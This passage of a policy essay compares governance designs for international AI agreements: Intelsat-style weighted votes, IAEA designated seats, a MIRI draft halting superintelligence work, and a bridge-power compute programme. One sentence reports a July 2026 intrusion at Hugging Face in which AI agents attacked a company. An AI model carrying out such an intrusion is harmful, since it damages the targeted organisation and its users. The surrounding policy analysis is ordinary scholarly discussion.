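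Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains the voting rule. Each member's votes equalled its percentage share of the system, which depended on its expected use. The United States began with about 61%, European countries together had 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them. (Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, probably by mistake, because that figure doesn't fit the minimum share it reports.)

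A simple majority settled ordinary matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had:

61 + 12.5 = 73.5

Canada, Australia and Japan could not supply 12.5 votes, so the United States needed some European support. To block a decision, opponents needed more than 26.5 of the 39 votes the United States did not hold. The Europeans could do this if nearly all of them voted together.

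They could not always block a decision for long. If the committee had not decided certain matters within 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 extra votes, exactly the combined total of Canada, Australia and Japan. The United States could then go ahead without European support. In practice, according to Forethought, members made most decisions unanimously.

The founders also protected the American majority by capping newcomers' combined share at 17%. If newcomers reached that cap, the founders would keep 83% of the votes, and the American share would fall from 61% to about 50.6% (61% of 83%).

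Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* adapts the model to AI. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. China would not be a founder. Votes would be based on investment, and the United States would have 52%, so it could win any simple-majority vote and block any proposal that needed a larger majority. Members would ban frontier training outside the project.

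### Seats for the most advanced: the IAEA board

The IAEA guarantees advanced states seats on its 35-member board but gives them no extra votes. Under Article VI of the IAEA's statute, the outgoing board designates 13 members each year. Ten are the states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", and the other three are the most advanced in regions that the ten do not cover. The General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, elects the remaining 22.

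Each board member has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority and the budget needs two thirds, so 12 states can block a budget if everyone votes. No state has a veto. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations by 19 votes to 3, although Russia and China voted against.

The statute has no test for "most advanced", and the board that makes the choice includes the states that already hold these seats. During the 1950s negotiations, Egypt argued that countries claiming this status should have to prove it. A similar rule for AI would have the same problem. The United States and China would obviously qualify, but it would be hard to decide who should get the other eight places because computing power, published models and testing expertise would each produce a different list.

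Suppliers would also want seats. Belgium, then a leading producer of uranium, told the negotiators that the agency could not exist without countries like itself. The Netherlands, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, and South Korea, which makes much of the memory those chips use, could make a similar argument today.

### A council of two

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Their draft agreement would stop the development of superintelligence until researchers knew how to build it safely, which could take decades. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and require runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ to be approved and monitored. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.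 The draft would also ban research that could make superintelligence possible with less computing power.

Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council to govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. If the two had equal votes, neither could outvote the other, so each would have a formal veto. Scher and colleagues would let other states with significant power or leverage over AI join the Council later, but they want changes to the terms to require the consent of only a few states. All countries would be welcome as ordinary parties.

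They argue that neither power can do this alone. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused by itself. If both paused without enforcing the limit elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years. Their coalition would therefore offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure, apply sanctions and export controls to those that refused, and disrupt dangerous projects as a last resort.

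### Gaining weight without the United States and China

Abecassis and colleagues propose that "bridge powers", countries with strong research but too few resources to stay at the frontier alone, build frontier models together. The idea gained support after the June 2026 order cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models. Members would contribute money, computing power, data or staff and get access to the models in return. Abecassis and colleagues suggest a few core facilities and appointed managers who can decide quickly under government oversight, but they leave the detailed rules to the founders.

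The evidence for its computing assumptions is mixed. The G7 countries other than the United States had known computing clusters totalling 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. These counts miss most of the world's chips, but the gap is real. The main hope for narrowing it is five European "gigafactories", planned for 2027, each with at least 100,000 advanced chips.

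If those chips were H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, one gigafactory could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. That is in the range of the largest training runs of 2025, so a joint programme could plausibly train one model of that class. But all five gigafactories together would equal only about 3% of the AI Index's 2026 estimate of world capacity. Newer chips would raise the figure, but American companies are buying them too. Those companies also need computing power for experiments and for serving customers, and a programme with enough capacity for one large run has little room for a failed one.

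The cost assumptions are less convincing. The blueprint starts from $480 million for the leading training run of 2025 and multiplies it by 2.4 each year, which gives about $6.6 billion in 2028. The cost of a leading cluster, growing 1.9 times a year, would reach $20.6 billion by then, roughly the whole €20 billion the EU has committed. A footnote reports much higher estimates, including one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of $5–10 billion for a single run in 2026. At the same growth rate, that would be $29–58 billion in 2028.

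Abecassis and colleagues answer that DeepSeek and Mistral came close to the frontier while spending much less, and that members don't have to match American budgets. They also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who left long ago for Californian laboratories, and it gives little indication of how many would return.

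The most serious difficulty is that the programme would need American chips, a point conceded in two other footnotes. The US government could slow the programme by refusing export licences, which would give it a de facto veto over a project meant to reduce dependence on Washington. Members would have some leverage in return, because American chip companies need Dutch and Japanese machines and Korean memory.

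The plan makes more sense as a way to give its members a better fallback than as a way to overtake the leaders, which looks doubtful. A model a year behind would still keep hospitals and ministries running if Washington cut off access again, and governments that can survive a cut-off can refuse more demands in a negotiation.

### Would the leading powers accept?

| Design | Members with the main role | Voting rule | Who could block |
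|---|---|---|---|
| Two-track summits | 16 candidates, including the United States and China | Members vote on hosts; states choose whether to sign declarations | Nobody, for a declaration |
| Intelsat, 1964 | The United States and its allies | Votes by share of use; major decisions need 12.5 votes beyond the largest member's | The United States; the Europeans together, on some matters for only 60 days |
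| AGI project on the Intelsat model | Nine founders, without China | Votes by investment | The United States, with 52% |
| IAEA board | 13 designated and 22 elected states | One vote each; simple majority, or two thirds for the budget | No single state |
| MIRI draft | The United States and China at first | Joint council | Either of them, if votes are equal |
| Bridge-power programme | Middle-sized countries | Left to the founders | The United States in practice, through chips |

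The two-track summits would be the easiest option for both powers to accept because they carry little risk. China might welcome Track 1, since it is not a member of the network of safety institutes. The Trump administration would probably object more to the subject than to the structure.

An AI project modelled on Intelsat would give the United States control that it mostly has already through its companies and chip rules. When Intelsat was founded in 1964, the United States needed other countries to host ground stations. The closest equivalent today is its need for the allied chip supply chain, and Forethought argues that it depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. Even so, American laboratories would have to stop frontier training outside the project, which would meet far more resistance than anything asked of the satellite industry.

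China would have little reason to join a body with weighted votes. If votes were proportional to computing power and major decisions followed the Intelsat rule, Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate would give the United States 72% of the votes and China about 10%. Blocking a major decision would take more than 15.5%, so China could not do it alone. The older estimate that Abecassis and colleagues use would give about 75% to the United States and 15% to China. Blocking would then take more than 12.5%, so China could narrowly do it alone. In both cases, the United States would still decide ordinary matters by itself.

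The MIRI draft fits China's real influence better, because it treats the two powers as equals. But the United States would have to give up its lead. Inspectors would also need continuing physical access to chips in both countries at first, and Wilkinson and colleagues give reason to think China would refuse this. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

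### Would other countries accept?

The IAEA's history suggests that guaranteed seats for a few can be acceptable if others get enough in return. India and other developing countries disliked the designated seats, but none of the twelve states that prepared the draft blocked it. The compromise included seats for eight regions and elections by the full membership. Most governments would probably accept an AI board like this more easily than the other designs, though the two powers might like it least.

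Intelsat's European members accepted a minority position because they had no good alternative. Forethought reports that they considered threatening to build a rival system, then realised that they lacked the technology. Countries that depend on American models now face a similar situation. They might accept a small share of the votes in exchange for guaranteed access to them, which they lacked in June 2026.

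The MIRI draft would require the most from outsiders, who would have to open their data centres to monitoring and give up frontier development under rules that two other governments could change. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join once they understand the danger. Some would probably join to avoid sanctions, much as Gruber's theory of go-it-alone power predicts. Reluctant members would weaken the agreement, which relies on local police and customs officers to find hidden chips.

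The two-track summits would cause less resentment because non-members would lose only some influence over non-binding texts, though African and Latin American governments would still notice that they were the ones left out.

### Changing the rule as capabilities spread

A rule that fits today's distribution of power may look absurd in ten years, and it can be hard to change. China joined the IAEA in 1984, and that year the agency's members approved an amendment to add one more seat for the most advanced states. The amendment did not take effect until 1990.

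Reforming the rest of the board has been harder. A proposal in a 1997 IAEA document would have abolished the worldwide category of advanced states and divided its seats among the eight regions. In 1999 the members approved an amendment that would make similar changes and enlarge the board to 43 seats. Amendments need ratification by two thirds of the member states, and according to Mayhew this one was still not in force in September 2026.

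Intelsat changed much faster because its founders had agreed in advance to renegotiate. The 1964 agreement required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference within three months. New terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American share of votes at 40% and transferred management from an American company to Intelsat itself by 1979.

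The old agreement stayed in force until a new one replaced it, so the United States could have dragged out the talks to keep its majority. An AI agreement could avoid this by ending on a fixed date unless the members renewed it. Newcomers would then have more leverage, because the leading powers would also lose something if talks failed. But a limit on dangerous training might lapse when it was most needed. A safer version would let the special voting rights expire but keep the limit.

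The other designs depend on existing members to admit new ones. Track 1 members would review their own criteria, which is easy to do but gives outsiders no right to join. The MIRI council could expand, but its first two members would presumably decide when. Under its draft, a third country could hardly become a frontier power legally, so the council might never have to admit one.

### Preparing for a crisis

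None of the binding designs is likely to win American and Chinese support soon. Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress may come only after a crisis. They compared the responses to the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic.

They concluded that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when the problem is undeniable, it hurts all the major powers about equally, it falls in a field where people trust the experts, and institutions to coordinate a response already exist. The financial crisis met all four conditions, and stronger international banking rules followed. The pandemic was global and urgent, but governments argued over its origins and competed for vaccines. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face did not meet all four conditions either, because American-built agents had attacked an American company and China had suffered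 no comparable harm.

Their advice is mostly about having things ready:

- Governments should make their draft agreements modular, so that they can fit them to the crisis, and include "red lines" for unacceptable risks. American officials had a draft on certain refrigerant gases years before governments agreed to phase them down in 2016.
- AI safety institutes should have a formal role and budget for crises, beyond testing and advice.
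- Companies and governments should prepare ways to shut down or patch a dangerous model quickly, and share information about failures.
- Diplomats and technical experts in rival countries should have private channels before they need them.

Scher and colleagues would object that a crisis may come too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who might train another, and a superintelligent system might leave no chance to recover. The two views conflict less in practice, because a government that shares this fear would also want a finished draft.

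A crisis would probably strengthen leadership by a small group of states, since authority tends to concentrate in emergencies and states with a draft ready would set the terms. Middle-sized countries therefore have a particular reason to write drafts now. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest discussing these drafts informally at the UN's Global Dialogue.
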